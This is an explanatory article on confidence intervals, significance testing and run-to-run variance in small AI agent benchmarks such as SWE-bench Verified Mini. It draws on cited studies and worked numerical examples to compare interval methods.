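# Statistical uncertainty and unstable rankings in small AI agent benchmarks

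## What does a score on a small agent benchmark estimate?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps. The agent can open files, run commands or browse web pages, and it sees the results before it continues. The scaffold contains the prompts, the tools, the control loop and the rule for when to stop. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check of each result, and publish the scores on ranked lists called leaderboards. Many agent benchmarks have between 30 and 100 tasks. At that size, chance alone can shift a score by several percentage points, which is often more than the gap between adjacent agents on a leaderboard. Medical statisticians have worked with samples this small for decades, and most of the methods that agent benchmarks need already exist.

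### One task, from bug report to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug in an open-source Python project. One task comes from Grosse's report *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, about Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames ending in a line break because two pieces of code checked them against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested other markers for the start and end of the pattern.

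According to Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, an agent attempting this task receives the text of the report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises two agents' attempts. Each found the right file and changed the pattern in both places. System A wrote two test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django's settings, then a third that tested the new patterns on their own. When that one worked, the agent submitted its change without running Django's existing tests. Its log for this two-line change is 98,806 characters long. System B compared the old and new patterns side by side and then ran Django's 494 authentication tests, all of which passed.

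Each of these attempts is a run, meaning one try by one agent at one task. A grader, here a program that executes tests on the changed code, then checks whether the run passed. According to CodeSOTA, a guide to AI benchmarks, a run passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. There is no partial credit, and neither the agent's care nor the exact wording of the fix affects the result. Django's own fix, for instance, replaced only the marker at the end of the pattern and kept the old one at the start, where it made no difference.

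The benchmark records each attempt at a task, however long or clumsy, as a one if the agent solves the task and a zero if it doesn't. A full run is one attempt at every task, and the score is the share of tasks the agent solved.

A score measures the performance of the model and its scaffold together. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton University, tests agents on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Its leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, at 54% with a scaffold made for programming and 6% with a general-purpose one.

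### Why the benchmarks are small

Agent benchmarks are small mainly because running them is expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used HAL's cost data for the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and found that costs per task ranged from $0.08 to $32.00, depending on the model and the scaffold, with a median of $3.26. At the median, running a single agent once on all 500 tasks costs about $1,630. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 off a benchmark of 300 web tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

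The table gives the sizes of five benchmarks in common use, with the average price of a full run in HAL.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Weight of one task in the score | Average cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (public part) | multi-step searches on the web | 33 | 3.0 points | $120 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduces the results of research papers | 45 | 2.2 points | $109 |
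| SWE-bench Verified Mini | repairs faults in Python projects | 50 | 2.0 points | $326 |
| TAU-bench Airline | handles airline customers' requests | 50 | 2.0 points | $49 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | works at a command line | 89 | 1.1 points | not in HAL |

Good tasks are also hard to get. Models may have been trained on public test questions, so test sets need new material, which is expensive to collect. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives this as one reason high-quality test sets are sometimes small. For an agent task, somebody also has to build the starting environment and write a grader that accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones.

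The same costs discourage repetition. Kapoor and colleagues relied on single runs for most of their evaluations and say they could not afford the repeats needed to build confidence intervals. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential agent benchmarks whose scores were published without intervals or significance tests. It also names two exceptions. τ-bench, the family to which TAU-bench Airline belongs, introduced a measure of whether an agent succeeds on every one of several repeated tries, and BrowserGym, a collection of web benchmarks, included uncertainty estimates. The papers without intervals mostly focused on large gaps in ability, where a margin of error of several points matters little. It matters much more on a 50-task leaderboard where the top two agents are 4 points apart, a difference of two tasks.

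### Two quantities behind one number

If an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, its 60% score describes one full run of the benchmark. People almost always use that score to estimate one of two other quantities.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the agent does on exactly these tasks, averaged over all the runs it might have made. If pᵢ is the probability that a run at task i passes, then for n tasks

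benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Johnson and Helm define an agent's score in this way. Generalized accuracy is the average of the same probability over the wider class of tasks that the benchmark represents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases his whole analysis on that wider class, which he calls a "super-population" and describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

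Benchmark accuracy is the relevant quantity for judging whether a leaderboard would keep the same order if it were rerun next week. A company choosing an agent for its own code needs to know generalized accuracy, because the agent will work on problems in that code, not on Django bugs that Django's developers fixed years ago.

Chance affects estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differently. At one extreme, an agent's behaviour is perfectly repeatable, with pᵢ equal to 1 on 30 of the tasks and 0 on the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and a second full run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 50 tasks of the same kind might have included 26 that it can solve, or 35. At the other extreme, an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, whichever tasks are chosen. Its score then varies only because of chance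 within the runs, and a second attempt at the same 50 tasks could produce 26 successes, or 35.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. HAL's leaderboard has an entry for Claude Opus 4.1 with two full runs on the same 50 tasks, one scoring 54% and the other 68%, a difference of seven tasks. The better run alone would tie the agent for second place, while the worse run would tie it with the agents in fourth to sixth. One run cost about $1,790 and the other $913, which suggests that something in the set-up had changed, so luck may not explain the whole difference. The leaderboard shows the pair as 61% plus or minus 7 percentage points and labels that range a confidence interval, but it is only the range between the two results.

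An interval for generalized accuracy is wider than one for benchmark accuracy from the same data because it has to allow for luck in the choice of tasks as well as in the runs. In NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of work by Keller and colleagues, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Those were question-and-answer tests without agents, but the same reasoning applies to agent benchmarks. Whether a table of results shows that model A beats model B can therefore depend on which accuracy is meant.

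Even if a score is meant to describe only the benchmark's own tasks, the tasks and the scaffold need to be specified. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones it could validate on its own machines. SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in the same simple scaffold to make comparison easier, but they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that scaffold are not necessarily comparable.

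### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a company knows from thousands of cases that its current agent solves half of the bug reports of a certain kind. A new agent attempts 50 fresh reports of that kind, once each, and solves 30. Is the new agent better than the current one?

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed score and the true rate, over many imagined repetitions with new tasks and new runs. Here it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of such repetitions. The usual approximation extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, which gives a range of about 46% to 74% and includes the old agent's 50%.

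A p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no improvement, which here means that the new agent's true rate is also 50%. Under that assumption, the agent would solve 30 or more tasks, or 20 or fewer, 20% of the time, so the p-value is 0.20. This does not mean that there is a 20% chance of no improvement, because the calculation already assumes no improvement.

By convention, a difference is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With 50 tasks, the new agent would have to solve at least 33 to be significantly better, or at most 17 to be significantly worse. If its true rate is 50%, either result would be a false positive, meaning a significant result when there is no true difference. The chance of a false positive is 3.3%. It isn't exactly 5% because the agent can only solve a whole number of tasks, and moving the thresholds to 32 and 18 would raise the chance to 6.5%.

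Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. If the new agent's true rate is 60%, it will solve at least 33 tasks only 24% of the time, so the company would miss a ten-point improvement about three times in four. If the true rate is 70%, the power is 78%. A result of "no significant difference" on 50 tasks is therefore weak evidence that two agents are equally good.

### What small clinical trials do

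Trials of treatments for rare diseases, and many early trials of new drugs, have a few dozen patients. Each patient is expensive, and doctors cannot simply recruit more. Someone running a 50-task benchmark at several hundred dollars per full run is in roughly the same position, and the habits careful trialists use to handle small samples transfer well to such benchmarks.

Trialists fix the main outcome and the analysis before they see any results. For an agent benchmark, that means writing down the tasks, scaffold, grader and number of runs in advance. A developer who tries six versions of a prompt and reports the best score is partly selecting for luck. Trialists also use exact methods, which calculate probabilities from the possible counts of successes. The bell curve approximates those counts well in large samples but poorly in small ones, especially near 0% or 100%.

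Clinical trialists use paired comparisons where they can. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments, one after the other, so differences between patients cancel out. Running two agents on the same tasks pairs their results in the same way without any extra work, and Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free". Trialists also apply a stricter standard to each comparison when they make several. A leaderboard with 33 entries has 528 possible pairs, and if there were no real differences between the agents, testing each pair at the 5% level would yield an average of one false positive in every twenty tests.

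Benchmarks have one advantage over clinical trials: evaluators can reset a task, whereas a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back to the untreated state. An evaluator can restore Django's code to the same starting point and run the agent again as often as the budget allows. A second agent can also start from that same code, unaffected by the first agent's attempt.

The weak point of the formulas for generalized accuracy is that they treat tasks as random draws from the wider class, when benchmark developers hardly ever draw tasks at random. For example, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark in which agents extract facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers. They started with roughly 17,000 genes and kept the 314 that had an expert summary, enough papers and usable reference answers. They then ranked these by number of checkable facts and took the top 100. This is a sensible way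 to build a benchmark, but the 100 genes resemble other well-studied genes far more than they resemble the 17,000 as a whole.

Clinical trials share this problem to some extent, since their patients are volunteers who met the entry criteria. Random assignment to treatments still makes the comparison within a trial fair. Running every agent on every task has a similar effect in a benchmark, but the comparison may not hold for other tasks.

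Sources disagree about how the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini were picked. HAL's page describes them as a random subset of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, while EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* page describes a careful selection that keeps the full set's distribution of difficulty. If the draw was random, standard formulas give the likely distance between a score on the 50 and a score on the 500. If someone matched the tasks on difficulty, the distance is probably smaller, but those formulas can't be used to calculate by how much. Human reviewers had already selected the 500 for clear descriptions, correct tests and feasible solutions. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore applies, at best, to bug reports that would have passed the same review. A company whose reports are vague or incomplete should expect its agent to do worse than the interval suggests.

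## How uncertain is a single score from a few dozen tasks?

The range of 46% to 74% for an agent that solved 30 of 50 tasks came from the usual approximation, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is called the normal or Wald interval. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), most language-model evaluations that report any uncertainty rely on this kind of approximation. It works tolerably well for a score of 60% on 50 tasks but fails badly for scores near 0% or 100%. Better methods take no more effort.

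### The score as a binomial count

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves x of them. If the tasks are independent random draws from a wider class, and the agent's average chance of solving a task from that class is p, then x follows a binomial distribution. This is also the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p:

P(x tasks solved) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

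where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks from n. The formula holds even though some tasks are harder than others, because the agent's chance of solving a randomly drawn task is p before anyone knows which task it is. It does need the draws to be independent, and related groups of tasks can make the real uncertainty much larger.

The p in this formula is generalized accuracy. A binomial interval is generally too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of tasks.

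### Where the normal interval breaks down

Over many repetitions, the observed score p̂ = x/n varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve, implies that p̂ falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time if n is large. Nobody knows p, so the Wald interval uses the observed score in its place:

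p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The interval is unreliable near 100% because its formula uses the observed score, p̂, in place of the agent's true success rate. If an agent solves all 50 tasks, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 50 successes prove the agent never fails. If it solves 49, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. Scores of 94% and 96% on 50 tasks also produce upper limits above 100%.

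Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. An agent whose true success rate is 98% will solve all 50 tasks 36% of the time. The Wald interval excludes the true rate whenever this happens, so its coverage is only 64%.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) calculated the Wald interval's coverage for samples of 20 across the whole range of true rates. Coverage averaged 85.1% and fell close to zero when the true rate was near 0% or 100%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the interval's coverage "chaotic" and warned that the textbook rules for when it is safe to use are misleading. Coverage is erratic because an agent can only solve a whole number of tasks, so a tiny change in the true rate can put that rate outside the interval for one possible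 result, such as 43 of 50.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, starts from the same bell curve but leaves p in the standard error. It consists of every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(n·p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

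Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of the Wilson interval is the score the agent would have if it had attempted roughly four more tasks and solved half of them. For 30 of 50, the centre is 59.3% and the interval is 46.2% to 72.4%. The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies the calculation by adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. For 30 of 50, it is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

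The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact method and does without the bell curve. For each possible true rate, it asks whether the observed count would be surprisingly high or surprisingly low. The lower limit is the rate at which the agent would have a 2.5% chance of solving x tasks or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving x or fewer. An agent with a true rate of 45.2% would solve at least 30 of 50 tasks 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 73.6% would solve at most 30 of them equally rarely, so the interval is 45.2% to 73.6%. No trial and error is necessary, because the limits are quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

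- lower limit: the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
- upper limit: the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

When x is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when x equals n the upper limit is 1.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is how plausible each true success rate was considered before the test. Under a uniform prior, all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After x successes in n tasks, the true rate then has a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, under what is called the beta-binomial model. The middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval, and for 30 successes in 50 tasks it runs from 46.1% to 72.4%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range. A confidence interval does not support that statement, although people often read it that way.

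The prior has less influence than newcomers tend to expect. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves that ranking models by the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by average score. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true rates clustered in a narrow range, the uniform prior made the intervals wider than necessary, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

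The table applies all four methods to three results on 50 tasks. The middle result matches the 6% that HAL lists for o4-mini with a general-purpose scaffold.

| Method | 30 of 50 solved | 3 of 50 solved | 0 of 50 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 46.4% to 73.6% | −0.6% to 12.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 46.2% to 72.4% | 2.1% to 16.2% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 45.2% to 73.6% | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
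| Bayesian, uniform prior | 46.1% to 72.4% | 2.2% to 16.2% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

For scores near 50%, the choice of method moves the interval's limits by about one percentage point. The choice matters more for low scores. At 3 of 50, the Wald interval excludes true rates between 13% and 16%, which the other three intervals include.

### No successes, no failures and the rule of three

Scores of 0% and 100% are common on small benchmarks, and they are the easiest to read too much into. If an agent's true success rate is p, its chance of failing all 50 tasks in a benchmark is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 2.5% and solving for p gives the exact upper limit for a score of 0 out of 50, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%. By symmetry, an agent that solves all 50 tasks has a lower limit of 92.9%.

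Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They use the rule of three, which says that if no events occur among n patients, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and medical journals have discussed it since 1975.

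The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% instead of 2.5%, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 50 tasks the rule gives 6%, and the precise figure is 5.8%. Both are lower than the 7.1% above because the rule of three is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided equivalent is about 3.7/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the one-sided limit is about 4.6/n.

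For agents, the rule is most useful for rare and harmful behaviour. If an agent wrongly deletes no files in 50 runs, each on a different task, the data are still compatible with a deletion rate as high as one run in 17. An evaluator would need about 300 runs without a wrongful deletion to bring the upper limit down to 1%. The number of recorded events also depends on how hard anyone looked for them, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for drug trials. A grader that only checks whether the requested change works will not record that the agent deleted a file elsewhere.

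*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which studies runs that pass without properly completing the task, uses Wilson intervals throughout because its task sets are relatively small and many of the rates are close to zero. At such rates, a Wald interval would imply certainty "simply because no events were observed".

### How the width depends on the number of tasks

The next table gives the width of the exact 95% interval, in percentage points, for benchmarks of four sizes.

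| Tasks | 60% solved | 90% solved | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 24 | 12 |
| 50 | 28 | 18 | 7 |
| 100 | 20 | 13 | 4 |
| 500 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

For scores away from the extremes, the interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. At a score of 60%, going from 50 tasks to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified narrows the interval from 28 points to 9 but costs ten times as much. Even with 500 tasks, the range is about 56% to 64%.

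The intervals narrow as scores approach 100% because the results of a nearly perfect agent vary less. They also become lopsided, so a single "plus or minus" figure cannot describe them. For a score of 45 out of 50 (90%), the exact interval is 78% to 97%, which extends 12 points below the score but only 7 above it.

These widths describe one agent's score and are a poor guide to whether two agents differ on the same tasks.

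### Why exact intervals are conservative

Clopper-Pearson intervals are called exact because their coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Their coverage is nearly always higher than 95%, which makes them wider. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) attributes this to the fact that the number of successes must be a whole number. With such a limited set of possible results, no ordinary interval can have coverage of exactly 95% at every true rate.

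The company testing its new agent against a known rate of 50% had the same problem, because it could choose a false-positive rate of 3.3% or 6.5% but nothing in between. At that true rate, Wilson's method gives 6.5%, so its coverage falls slightly short of 95%. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it gives 3.3%.

The table below gives the coverage of 95% intervals on 50 tasks for three true rates. The Bayesian interval has the same coverage as Wilson's at these rates.

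| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 87.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 98% | 63.5% | 92.2% | 98.2% |

The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* reports a mean of 95.3% for samples of 20. But coverage dips when the true success rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, an agent with a true rate of 0.35% will solve at least one of 50 tasks about 16% of the time. The Wilson interval then starts just above the true rate and misses it, so coverage is 84%.

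For most purposes, the extra width of the exact interval matters little. At 30 of 50, it is 28.4 points wide and Wilson's is 26.2, and about nine more tasks would narrow the exact interval to Wilson's width. The difference matters when a result is close to a threshold. Suppose the company's new agent had solved 32 of 50 tasks, against a known 50% for the current one. The company would declare an improvement if it used the Wilson interval, 50.1% to 75.9%, which excludes 50%, but not if it used the exact interval, 49.2% to 77.1%.

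The choice of method depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, the Jeffreys prior. Both suit a leaderboard, where readers want a fair picture of many scores and occasional slight undercoverage does little harm. A developer who promises that an agent takes a dangerous action in fewer than 5% of cases has reason to prefer Clopper-Pearson, because its guarantee also holds for true rates near 0% or 100%, where Wilson's coverage dips.

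### Is the normal approximation good enough?

Two papers that evaluators often consult give opposite advice. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the central limit theorem and using an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, with a "clustered" version for questions that come in related groups. He thinks ordinary cases don't need the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. His justification applies to benchmarks with many questions, but he doesn't say how many. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000, mainly so that they can detect differences of about 3 points, but one of the benchmarks in his examples has only 164.

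Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. They tested it on simulated results, for which the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each, for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. For every set, they calculated intervals by several methods, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

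With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%. If an agent solves every task, every resample is also a perfect score, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four set sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. In a separate simulation with related groups of questions, Miller's clustered version of the normal interval also contained the true value too rarely on small sets.

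They also found the problem in real data. On a 20-question test in which agents spell out words by calling one tool per letter, the normal intervals for some models extended past 100% or shrank to a single point.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but deny that it becomes safe at any fixed number. Coverage of 92.5% means that the intervals miss the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which is a real but modest fault. Much of the shortfall comes from true rates near 0% or 100%, which come up often when rates are drawn evenly from the whole range. With 100 tasks, the Wald interval's coverage is 94% if the true rate is 50% and 87% if it is 98%. A Wald interval is therefore not very misleading for a 60% score on 50 tasks, but it is seriously wrong for a 96% score.

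Still, there is no good reason to keep using the Wald interval on small benchmarks. SciPy, a standard Python library, calculates Wilson and exact intervals in a line or two of code, and they perform at least as well when n is large. Later simulations also support dropping the Wald interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared methods on samples of 10 to 250 and found it and the basic bootstrap the least accurate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used both artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. He recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass-or-fail score on 15 to 100 items and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100. Bowyer and colleagues also like Wilson's interval but prefer Bayesian methods overall because these extend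 more easily to complicated designs.

### Three attempts at one task

The most dramatic failure of the Wald interval in agent research comes from D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They built a benchmark of 15 phone apps in which agents tap and type their way through tasks such as sending a payment. Each task appears in many configurations, with different data, colours and starting screens. They wanted an interval for an agent's success rate on a single configuration, so n here is the number of attempts at that configuration, typically three, and not the number of tasks. (For the score on the whole benchmark they use another method, a hierarchical bootstrap.)

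D'Oro and colleagues based their simulation on results from three leading models on about 19,500 configurations. About 68% of these had a success rate of 0%, and about 32% had a rate of 100%. An agent that fails three times might still succeed on the fourth attempt, so they gave each configuration a plausible true rate instead of using the observed one. After three failures, for instance, they drew the true rate from Beta(0.5, 3.5), which averages 12.5%. They then simulated new attempts and calculated the Wald and Wilson intervals. With three attempts, the Wald interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%.

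The Wald interval's coverage is 25% almost entirely because its intervals often have zero width. An agent with a true success rate of 12.5% fails three times in a row 67% of the time, and the Wald interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Averaged over all the true rates in the simulation, three new attempts all succeed or all fail about 74% of the time. The interval misses the true rate in all of those cases, so its coverage could not have exceeded 26%.

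The 25% coverage depends on the true rates assumed in the simulation, and with other rates it could be well above or below that. For example, the simulation contains no configurations that are truly impossible for an agent, for which an interval of 0% to 0% would be correct. Whatever the true rates, the interval has zero width whenever all the attempts agree. The split between 0% and 100% may also be weak evidence of how consistent agents are. The paper reports 7,740 runs for each of the three models, little more than one per configuration, and a single run can only score 0% or 100%.

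Wilson's interval avoids the collapse, but it can't supply information that three attempts don't contain. After three failures it runs from 0% to 56%.

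## Do repeated runs make up for having few tasks?

Running an agent five times on each of 50 tasks produces 250 results, but they provide much less information than one run on each of 250 tasks. Repeated runs average out the random variation between an agent's attempts at the same task, but not the variation that comes from which 50 tasks the benchmark contains. How much they help depends on which source of variation is larger, and on whether the score is meant to describe only those 50 tasks or others like them.

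### Two parts of the variance

Statisticians measure luck of this sort as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variances from independent sources add up. Suppose an agent makes one run at one task drawn at random from the wider class. The result is a one or a zero, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's generalized accuracy. That variance has two parts:

p(1 − p) = B + W.

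B is the variance between tasks in pᵢ, the agent's chance of solving task i. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks, and equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A task adds the most to W when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it.

If the agent makes r runs at each of n tasks, the variance of its score is

B/n + W/(n·r).

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the term with W, so the variance cannot fall below B/n no matter how many runs are added.

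The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = B/(B + W).

It is 1 for an agent whose results never change on a rerun, and 0 for an agent with the same chance of solving every task. The standard error of the score is then

√( p(1 − p)/n · (ICC + (1 − ICC)/r) ).

The table applies this to an agent that scores 60% on 50 tasks with an ICC of 0.6. The last column leaves out B, which is irrelevant to benchmark accuracy because the tasks are fixed.

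| Runs per task | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 5.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 5.4 points | 0 |

Running each task five times costs five times as much as running it once, but reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy by less than a fifth. Running 250 different tasks once each would reduce that error to 3.1 points. For benchmark accuracy, five runs per task reduce the standard error by more than half.

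The 6.9-point standard error for a single run is the ordinary binomial standard error, which already includes both B and W. A Wilson interval from one full run is therefore valid for generalized accuracy, and repeats only make the estimate somewhat more precise.

Reruns help more when the ICC is lower. Miller gives an example where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the ICC one third. A second run per task cuts the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

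### Sixty thousand runs on the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much full runs of SWE-bench Verified differ when the agent stays the same. They tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, or word fragment). They ran each of the 12 set-ups on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual tasks.

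The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with the simpler scaffold. To a developer comparing those two runs, the 3.6-point difference would have looked like a respectable improvement.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation between full runs was higher at temperature 0 than at nonzero temperature in four of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and lower in none. A model at temperature 0 always takes the most likely token, so its runs should be identical, but rounding errors can change which token is most likely. These errors depend on the hardware and on how a server batches its requests.

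One changed token is often enough to make two runs diverge, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first difference between two runs was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one pair of runs at temperature 0 in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a Django class. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then set out to search for the class by name in one run and to look through Django's source code in the other. The first search covered a single file, and the model inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second search covered a whole directory, and the model solved the task.

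Lowering the temperature is a poor remedy. It cut DeepSWE-preview's average with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, so those runs measured a noticeably worse agent. Miller also warns that it can turn variance between runs into variance between tasks. If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a lower temperature turns each one into either 0% or 100%, B triples from 1/12 to 1/4 and reruns can no longer reduce any of the uncertainty.

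To work out how many full runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues used a standard formula:

runs per agent = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ/Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between full runs, and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The median σ was 1.5 points. At that σ, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 full runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36.

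This calculation supports claims about those 500 tasks only, because it accounts for σ, the variation between reruns of the same tasks, but not for B. For an agent with a score of 35% and an ICC of 0.6, the choice of 500 tasks leaves a standard error of 1.7 points in generalized accuracy even after unlimited runs. The figure of 9 runs also doesn't apply to small benchmarks, because σ is larger when there are fewer tasks. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.7 points on 50 similar ones.

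An estimate of σ from only ten scores is also imprecise. For a single set-up, a measured 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7, so detecting a 2-point difference could take anywhere from about 4 to about 30 runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance within each task and averaging the results, which uses far more of the data. In a simulation with five runs of 100 questions, the estimate from full-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) uses the within-task method for a benchmark in which agents write code for other agents to use, and reports the resulting rerun error separately from a standard error that reflects differences between tasks.

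### How consistent are agents on the same task?

The ICC of 0.6 in the example is a realistic middle value, but measured values vary widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions across three difficulty levels, and many of the questions require web searches or other tools. FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. They used only 50 of its 824 questions to save money. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES and from 0.30 to 0.77 across the levels of GAIA.

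Newer agents can be even more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs and two tasks in four runs, and it never fully solved the other six. These counts give an ICC of about 0.93.

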